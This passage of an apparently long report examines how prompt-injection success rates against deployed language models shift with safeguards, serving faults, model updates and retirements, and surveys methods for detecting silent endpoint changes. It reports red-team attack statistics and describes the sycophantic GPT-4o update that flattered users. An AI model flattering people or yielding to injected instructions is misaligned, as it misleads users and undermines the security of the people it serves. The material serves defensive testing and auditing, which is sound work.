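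Batching has a tiny effect on a security score. At a rate of 0.16%, fewer than one of the shop's 200 attacks would change its outcome. On the most fragile of the 15 models, about five would. If those five split between the two directions in the same proportion as the changes in the second study, the score would move by less than a point. Batching could still reverse the result of a borderline attack, and might explain some of the gap that Leong found between two backends serving GPT-4.1. Kadadekar's models were all much smaller than GPT-4.1, however, and large models that run across many chips may behave differently.

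### Safeguards outside the model

The clearest evidence about filters comes from a provider, Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives browser test results with and without additional safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the safeguards cut the success rate of prompt injections from 31.5% to 0.5%, or from about 406 successes to about six. On the shop's scale, the same weights would score 68.5 or 99.5 depending on a layer that the customer can't see.

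The size of this effect depends on what the model is doing. For Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, safeguards cut the success rate of single attack attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. The reduction was proportionally much smaller when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen. There, safeguards cut the rate at which attackers succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to an earlier VentureBeat report. Part of the difference between the two results comes from the larger number of attempts.

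Providers are more likely to replace safeguards with new ones than to switch them off altogether, which they rarely do. Anthropic has published a comparison of old and new safeguards. An automated attacker that adapted to the model's replies had 100 attempts in each browser environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
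|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each figure rests on at least 2,000 attempts. For Opus 4.5, the old safeguards changed the success rate by an amount small enough to be chance. Replacing them with the improved ones lowered the rate by 6 to 9 points for every model. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 lowered it by almost as much without safeguards, but by only half a point with the improved ones. A tester who saw only the final scores could easily have attributed an improvement from the safeguards to the weights.

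These safeguards are part of Anthropic's own browser products. VentureBeat notes that customers who call Opus 4.8 through the API don't get them. The shop uses the API, so the 0.5% figure doesn't apply to its assistant. But its traffic may pass through other filters, like the classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July.

A filter can only stop attacks that would otherwise have worked, so its effect shrinks as models improve. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% of scenarios.

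The provider's system prompt is another layer outside the weights. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. The card for Claude Mythos 5 describes safety problems that Anthropic "largely dealt with" by updating that prompt while it worked on the training of future models. The summaries of the two cards don't give the size of either effect.

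### Which changes are large enough to matter

The experiments used different models, attacks and judges, so a ranking can only be rough. This one is based on the largest effect that the evidence supports reasonably well, and it excludes cases in which the model had stopped working properly.

| Change | Size of effect | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on or off | 31 points | Opus 4.8 in a browser |
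| Further training on harmless data | 19 to 31 points, with wide margins | Two small models, 35 requests |
| 8-bit cache | 7% to 30% of refusals lost | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Reasoning on or off | 13 points | Qwen3.5-9B, no attacks |
| Weights in 4 bits | About 10 points, sometimes none | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-4B |
| Batch size | Usually under 1 point | 15 models |

The ranking of safeguards in first place is the best supported, because the test made over a thousand attempts using real attacks on a large commercial model. Further training ranks second on much thinner evidence, and the cache ranks third because its effect varies so much between models. Kadadekar also reports that quantisation had much larger effects than batching in related tests on the same serving software, which is consistent with the bottom of the table.

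In F5's example, the score fell about 18 points, from around 93 to the mid-70s. A change of safeguards or new training could cause a drop that large, and a new cache format might on a fragile model. Batching could not, unless large models behave very differently from the small ones in these studies. If the provider keeps its promise of fixed weights, new training is also ruled out, and a change of safeguards becomes the first thing to suspect.

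The effects also depend on one another. The browser safeguards let through 0.5/31.5, or about 1.6%, of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose a provider with equally effective filters retrains its model, and the attack success rate without the filters rises from 10% to 30%. If the filters still catch the same share, the success rate against a customer's application rises from 0.16% to 0.48%, and a test with 200 attacks will almost certainly not detect the increase. The customer would discover that the model was weaker only when the provider relaxed the filters or an attacker found a way around them.

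## What providers say they change, and what went wrong

A customer whose score has fallen can check the provider's documents before running any experiment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish terms on how long a model name refers to the same model and how much warning customers get before a model is retired. OpenAI and Anthropic have also explained in detail how some of their changes made their products worse. These accounts show which layers go wrong in practice and how long it can take to find the cause, though they cover poor answers and flattery, and none gives an attack success rate.

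### What each provider promises

The terms in this table were current in autumn 2026, except for Google's definitions of its model names, which date from mid-2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that move | `chat-latest`, "regularly updated" | Short names for some models older than Claude 4.6 | `latest` names, after two weeks' notice |
| Names that stay | Dated snapshots | Full model IDs | Stable models, which "usually don't change" |
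| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months; three for specialised variants; perhaps two weeks for previews | 60 days | Two weeks for previews |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |

Anthropic makes the firmest promise, saying that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", but it reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. These statements are hard to reconcile because most engineers would call sampling part of a model's configuration, so it is safest to assume that only the weights are fixed. In 2025, Anthropic had described snapshots with the same date as "identical across all platforms" and told developers they could rely on stable performance.

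OpenAI has described its snapshots in similar terms. *Model comparison pages*, a post on its developer forum, quotes the phrase "so that performance and behavior remain consistent" and calls it a mistruth. Only outside measurements can show whether snapshots stay fixed in practice.

OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model, but its notice periods don't cover updates to a model that stays in service. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, partly to make its tone more measured. It updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both places on 28 May. Both models kept their product names.

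The notice periods also have an exception for when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although the policy's minimum is six months for generally available models. OpenAI's list of retirements doesn't include a reason for the shorter period.

The recommended replacement can change during the notice period too. In the summer, OpenAI told users of the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 to move to `gpt-5.6-sol`. By November it recommended `gpt-6.1-sol`. A company that had tested the first replacement in August would have had to test again or move to a model that OpenAI no longer recommended.

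Google makes the weakest promise. On 8 October 2026, it redirected two stable Flash models to newer versions, announcing the deprecation and the redirection in the same release-notes entry. The notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have emailed customers. One of the two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an introductory price that was meant to last until 31 December.

Google promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models, but it shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` 11 days after announcing the model's end on 26 February 2026. The name kept working but led to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

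A preview name that includes a date has not always kept pointing to the same version either. A user's forum post, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), quotes Google's announcement that the 03-25 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro now pointed to the 05-06 version. The user's tests suggested that this redirect had taken effect and then stopped. According to a reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the 05-06 name as well.

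Google has sometimes given much longer notice. In late 2025, its *Gemini deprecations* listed February 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google confirmed the retirement on 18 February and shut the model down on 1 June.

Google Cloud also sells Gemini models, under separate terms. It blocks new access to a model one month before retirement, and a request for a retired model typically returns an error. If two shops used the same retired model through the two services, the assistant on Google Cloud might stop working while the other carried on with a different model, which that shop would have more trouble noticing. The one-month block could also shut out an outside testing firm that opened its own account too late.

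None of these policies sets a notice period for changes to filters, routing or serving software. Yet filters had the largest well-supported effect on attack success in the experiments on individual layers.

### Seven changes that made a product worse

The table lists seven changes that Anthropic and OpenAI later explained in public. Only the last one altered a model's weights.

| Change | Layer | Dates | Models |
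|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Routing | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Nonsense fragments in replies | Server configuration | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Likeliest fragment dropped | Compiler and sampling software | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Claude Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, perhaps Sonnet 4 |
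| Less reasoning by default | Product setting | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | Product's conversation handling | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on reply length | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| More flattery | Weights | 24 to 29 April 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |

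### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when the router started sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made this error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On Amazon's cloud, which also sells Claude, the share peaked at 0.18%.

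These shares limit the effect the routing error could have had on a security score. Suppose the shop's assistant had used Sonnet 4, the test traffic had been misrouted at the average rate, and every misrouted attack had succeeded. The shop's score of 95 would have fallen by less than a point with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and to about 80 with 16%. The true effect was probably much smaller, and there may have been none.

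The average rate would have varied between customers, because once a request reached the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. In a test built from long conversations, a few conversations could have gone wrong from start to finish.

The second fault came from misconfigured servers using Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to text fragments that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English reply. The other two cloud platforms did not have this fault.

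The third fault could in principle have broken a firm refusal. To save time, the software that picks the next fragment first narrows the choice to likely candidates. Anthropic did this with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of these. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely fragment.

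Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 97% and "Sure" 2%. A small rounding error can't reverse that order, but if the software drops "Sorry", "Sure" becomes by far the most likely opening. The model might still refuse in its next sentence, because Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic does not report how often the bug occurred or whether it ever turned a refusal into compliance.

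A workaround had hidden the compiler bug for months. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely fragment at temperature 0, because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of precision and produced different results for which fragment was most likely. It added the workaround to treat the symptom. In late August 2025, it fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size, which operations had run before and even whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

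Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries it on a small share of traffic. Those checks did not reveal the problems users were reporting. The company partly blames noisy evaluations and privacy rules that kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve customers.

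Users began complaining in early August. The earliest entry in Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September, 35 days after the routing error began. According to that entry, the company had opened an incident the week before. A team that certified an application on Sonnet 4 in August could have tested a faulty service without knowing it.

The repair also affected how the models generate text. Anthropic replaced the approximate sampling method with an exact one and warned that this could slightly alter which unlikely word fragments the models could choose. Tests from July and October 2025 would therefore have used slightly different sampling software, although both fell outside the period of the faults.

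### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has its own settings and system prompt and reaches the model through the same API that customers use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in this outer layer. The API was not affected, so the shop's assistant would not have been affected either. Companies that had built agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit, were affected.

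The first change was a deliberate one. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change inside the product, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, and many found the assistant less intelligent. The experiments with Qwen3.5-9B give some reason to suspect that less reasoning can also affect safety, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning rather than different levels of effort.

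The second change was meant to save money by deleting the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but could no longer see why it had made its earlier choices. An agent that had worked out that a file contained hidden instructions might lose that conclusion a few steps later, although Anthropic reports no test of this.

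The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code, with enough surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The third change added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it, on the same day as the next release.

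A drop that small is hard to detect. If the model had passed 80% of the tasks before and 77% afterwards, a tester would need about 2,900 independent tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 attacks, the shop would have almost no chance of detecting a change of that size in its security score.

Users noticed the change before Anthropic could explain it. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match closely. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company at first implied that users were largely to blame.

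Nolan also cites figures from two outside companies. The testing company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates barely differ, and they measure the security of the code the model writes, not whether an attacker can manipulate the model. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but that figure combines security problems with other defects and unfinished tasks.

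### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o with new weights but the same name. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Reward signals rate the model's replies during training, which then makes highly rated replies more likely. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

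The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the evaluation results and user feedback more weight than the testers' concerns. Its safety evaluations, which can block a launch, focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The update presumably passed them, since OpenAI launched it, but the company gives no scores.

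By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. Someone who attacked ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the update, on the Saturday after it and early on the Monday would have faced three configurations, all called GPT-4o.

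A model trained to please its users might be easier to talk into an unauthorised refund, or it might become warmer in tone and still refuse as often as before. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say which happened, so a customer can't infer a loss of robustness from a rise in flattery. It also doesn't mention any effect on the dated GPT-4o snapshots that customers call through the API.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It now promises to tell ChatGPT users about updates of any size and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch.

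Providers sometimes publish the security effect of a change. Anthropic published attack success rates for both its old and improved browser safeguards, and acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 system card that the model resisted attacks less well on coding tasks than Opus 4.7 did. Those results came from planned releases, for which Anthropic had prepared attacks in advance. A provider can measure the security effect of an unplanned fault only if it continuously runs attacks against its live service, or saves the faulty configuration and attacks it later.

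### The case for updates and the case for pinning

Providers have good reasons to change what they serve. A model with a known weakness stays weak until someone retrains it, puts a filter in front of it or replaces it. OpenAI describes retiring models as a consequence of launching safer and more capable ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* attributes retirement to the need to free computing capacity for new models.

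Pinning means calling a fixed version by its full name instead of using an alias. The customer can then test a new version before switching and compare the two while both are available. Anthropic advises companies that run Claude Code through other firms' clouds to pin versions, and warns that otherwise an update can break the tool for their staff "without any action on your part".

An application pinned to one model version doesn't get the improvements in later versions, though it also avoids their regressions. Customers who stayed on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 missed a large improvement in resistance to the AIM jailbreak. Those who stayed on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 avoided a successor that two studies found weaker.

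Suppose a researcher publishes a new attack on the shop's model, and the provider releases a more resistant version 30 days later. If the shop uses an alias that switches to new versions immediately, it gets the improvement on day 30. If it pins a version and tests the new one for three weeks before switching, it gets the improvement on day 51. Now suppose the new version is worse. A shop with a pinned version finds this out during its tests and keeps the old version. A shop that uses the alias and tests every 90 days will run the weaker model for 45 days on average before its next test.

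Pinning the model version is usually the better choice for an assistant that can issue refunds, as long as the shop starts testing each new version when it appears rather than waiting for a retirement notice. If an attack is already causing losses, the shop may reasonably switch to a new version after a shorter test.

A pinned customer can still get some fixes. Anthropic can add or retrain a safety classifier in front of a model while keeping its promise about the weights, as it did with Claude Fable 5. A provider can use the layers outside that promise to protect customers who haven't upgraded, but a bad change to those layers can also reach them without a new model name.

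This may explain an oddity in how providers define a "legacy" model. Anthropic defines it as one that will no longer receive updates, and OpenAI used the same definition in its summer policy. If the weights of a pinned model never change, the updates that stop must be to something else. Neither company specifies whether that includes security filters, so a shop on a legacy model would need to ask.

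Pinning also works only until the provider retires the model. Anthropic lists twelve date-stamped Claude models that it has retired or is about to retire. For ten of them, retirement comes 12 to 17 months after the date in the name. Claude 3 Opus lasted about 22 months and Claude 3 Haiku about 25. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days after announcing its retirement. A team that takes two months to choose and test a replacement would have no time to spare.

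Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons when it retires them, and it has committed to preserving the weights. It hopes to make past models publicly available again. Until then, customers can't use the preserved weights to repeat an old test. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, arranged through its sales team.

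The interface around a pinned model can also change. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which rejects any request that includes the setting. Older versions still accept it for older models. A team that upgrades its test software should check that its attacks still reach the model.

### Withdrawal by government order

A government order can make a model unavailable with less warning than any of these policies provides. A US order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, including Claude Fable 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Anthropic's 60-day notice period applies to retirements but not to suspensions. Its deprecations list doesn't record the interruption and still gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.

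The owner of an application pinned to Fable 5 had to switch to another model or take the application offline. If the shop had switched, its customers would have been talking to a model that might never have been tested against the 200 attacks. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, so if the shop had returned to the same model name, it would not have been running the configuration it had tested. To keep operating through an interruption like this one, the shop would need a second model that had already passed the same tests.

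## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

The shop can't learn about a change from the provider's documents if the provider didn't announce it or hasn't noticed it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked the public documentation of nine providers. Eight kept a changelog, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in it. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one described in the provider's published safety tests.

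Asking the model about itself doesn't help. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about their size or the precision of their weights, and fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Kaplan points out that a model's description of itself comes from the same weights that may have changed. A customer can still examine the metadata attached to each reply, the probabilities behind it and the text itself.

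### Backend codes

OpenAI's fingerprint codes, which Leong used to compare two backends serving GPT-4.1, seem the obvious first place to look for unannounced changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from one account, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Nothing varied on the customer's side, so any variation in the codes came from OpenAI.

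| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

The chance that two randomly chosen requests have the same code is at most the share of requests with the most common code. So even for the steadiest snapshot, at least 81% of pairs of requests had different codes. A customer who investigated every new code would be investigating constantly.

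Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names, including the dated snapshots, is stable enough to base a security claim on. The code may change with the machine or the software build, and OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into it, so we can't conclude that OpenAI changed a snapshot's weights 37 or 163 times in two months. Some of the differences behind a new code may never affect a reply, while others could matter as much as the one Leong found.

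The codes are more useful for identifying which snapshot an alias points to. `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the May or November ones, which fits OpenAI's documentation of the alias. A sudden shift in the overlap to another snapshot would be good evidence that OpenAI had moved the alias.

Customers may soon lose this evidence, because OpenAI has deprecated the identifying code and its newer Responses API omits it. A stronger identifier is technically possible. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. They found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined.

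### The probabilities behind one fragment

Some endpoints return the model's probabilities for the likeliest next fragments, usually as logarithms and for between five and 20 fragments. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes. Their monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one fragment in reply and records the log probabilities. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because of batching and differences between machines, so the monitor repeats the request and compares averages from two periods. The test statistic is

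S = (1/k) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where *k* is the number of fragments seen in either period, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of fragment *i* in the first and second period. If a fragment is missing from one reply's list, the monitor gives it the lowest value on that list.

Suppose three fragments average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in March and −0.7, −1.2 and −3.1 in September. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. To test whether that is more than noise, the monitor pools the replies from both months, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S of at least 0.2.

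The researchers tested this on 290 altered copies of five open models, made by further training, adding noise or deleting weights. S was larger for a changed model than for an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. The figure was 87.8% for a set of multiple-choice algebra questions and 67.0% for a statistical comparison of longer replies. The smallest change the method detected was one step of fine-tuning, a single update of the weights after one training example. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices they used, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies.

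The method worked less well when training fitted only a small set of added weights, as Kaplan's did. In the smallest model, one step of this training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they required S to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a much stricter rule than in the laboratory. An S of 1.0 means the typical fragment became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the live monitor would probably have missed a single training step.

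It still flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights. Grok 4 and Microsoft's hosted copy of GPT-4o each had one of those three.

The monitor followed 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and flagged no changes. At the average rate, it would have flagged about six, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3% if changes occurred independently. By this measure, OpenAI's endpoints were steadier than most. One of them was `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 codes. The two findings are compatible because the live monitor compared averages over 24 hourly requests. If requests rotate among slightly different backends, the average can stay the same while the code changes.

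The researchers contacted four providers about earlier alarms, and none confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. One alarm, on a Chutes endpoint, was probably harmless. The text fragments had changed but their probabilities had not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software turns the model's output into text.

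Access is a bigger limitation, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Anthropic's API offered none when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. A shop whose assistant runs on an endpoint without them needs a method that uses only the response text.

### Prompts on the border

B3IT, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, is the cheapest such method so far. It uses prompts for which two fragments are practically tied as the most likely opening of the reply, like "Sorry" and "Sure" in the shop's borderline email. On such a prompt, rounding differences make the reply vary even at temperature 0. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model gives the same reply every time. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero,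 a tied prompt's sensitivity to such changes grows without limit, while a prompt with one clearly most likely opening reveals almost nothing.

To find these prompts, the monitor sends random one-fragment inputs three times each and keeps any that produce more than one reply. This worked on 78% of 131 endpoints. At each check, the monitor then sends five of the prompts three times each. An intact two-way tie gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If all five ties are intact, the chance that every prompt gives three identical replies is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

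In laboratory tests, B3IT was nearly as accurate as log probability tracking, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method cost $67 and was slightly less accurate. The researchers also followed 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these matches an entry in Together AI's changelog, which records that the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026.

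B3IT works best at the lowest temperature, but some of the newest models no longer let customers set the temperature. The shop could still use B3IT on an older snapshot, though it would have to find new border prompts after each change.

### Comparing samples of replies

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, a system that sends every endpoint the same fixed set of ordinary prompts. Each round consists of 800 requests of a few fragments each, spread over these prompts. Software converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have vectors that are close together. The collected vectors are the endpoint's fingerprint, which is unrelated to OpenAI's codes.

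To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results. If X and X′ are random replies from the first round, and Y and Y′ are random replies from the second, the energy distance is

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where E means the average and the bars mean the distance between two vectors. It measures how much further apart replies are between rounds than within them. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and the model only ever says "blue" or "green", which lie one unit apart. If "blue" makes up 50% of the replies in March and 70% in September, the average distance between rounds is 0.50. The distances within the rounds are 0.50 and 0.42, so the energy distance is 1.00 − 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08. If the shares had stayed equal, it would be zero.

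A permutation test then gives a p-value, as in log probability tracking. Because reacting to single p-values would soon produce a false alarm when tests are frequent, Stability Monitor accumulates evidence using e-values, which work like winnings in a fair game. If nothing has changed, a player who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The system declares a change when the accumulated evidence passes a preset threshold, and the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline. Until then, every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unusual first round could affect all of them.

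Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing a model on their own server while the monitor ran.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision of the weights | Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Detecting the lower temperature takes 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. That would take 18 hours at one fingerprint an hour, or four and a half days at one every six hours. In each test, the monitor recorded exactly one change.

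The results were less clear on real endpoints. In November 2025, the system monitored several companies that hosted the same version of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, but at another host, DeepInfra, nearly every new fingerprint triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over machines with different set-ups. If so, customers were seeing a shifting mix of set-ups rather than a series of updates. The alarm is of little use on an endpoint like that because it can't distinguish a new change from the usual variation.

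In December, the monitor flagged a change at a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### A cheaper model under the same name

A company that hosts someone else's model has a financial reason to serve something cheaper, such as a smaller model or a copy with fewer bits per weight. The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three resellers that claimed to offer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Eleven endpoints failed a test of the model's identity, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers.

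Some resellers' endpoints scored lower for harmfulness than the official model, and others scored almost twice as high. If the shop's testing team had bought access from a reseller to save money, its score of 95 might have been for a different model from the one that answers the shop's customers. Zhang and colleagues warn that a difference in behaviour doesn't identify its cause, and that passing the test once doesn't show that an endpoint will keep serving the advertised model.

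Subtle substitutions, such as replacing a model with its 8-bit copy, are much harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Knowledge tests barely helped, because Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one at full precision and 77.8% with 8-bit weights. A statistical comparison of replies worked better on large models, but not when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit copy. Checking for identical text would have made every host look dishonest, because replies from hosting companies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies when the models were set to always pick the most likely next fragment of text.

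Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each request. They send each prompt to the endpoint once and to their own copy of the model 100 times, then rank the endpoint's reply among those 100 by how predictable its wording is. If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly. With 100 prompts, the test reliably detected hidden system prompts that jailbreak the model, and it detected further training within the first pass through the data. But for two of three models, it flagged 8-bit copies only about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate.

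Any such audit also has to allow for honest differences. Two hosts can serve the same weights with different temperatures, default system prompts or penalties for repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed their audit around this problem. They have a local copy of the advertised model score how surprising each reply is, compared with what that model would typically write:

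z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The audit then adjusts the temperature used for scoring until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, which shift the scores of all replies together. With a substitute model, some individual replies still have unusual scores. The audit counts the replies with *z* above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups. In one case, the limit was five replies out of 200.

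Across 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, an audit of 200 requests caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. When Mei and colleagues set the limit for an adapted version of the rank test to allow for the same range of honest set-ups, it never caught 10% substitution on the same short replies. The rank test's sensitivity therefore depends partly on knowing how an honest host would run the model.

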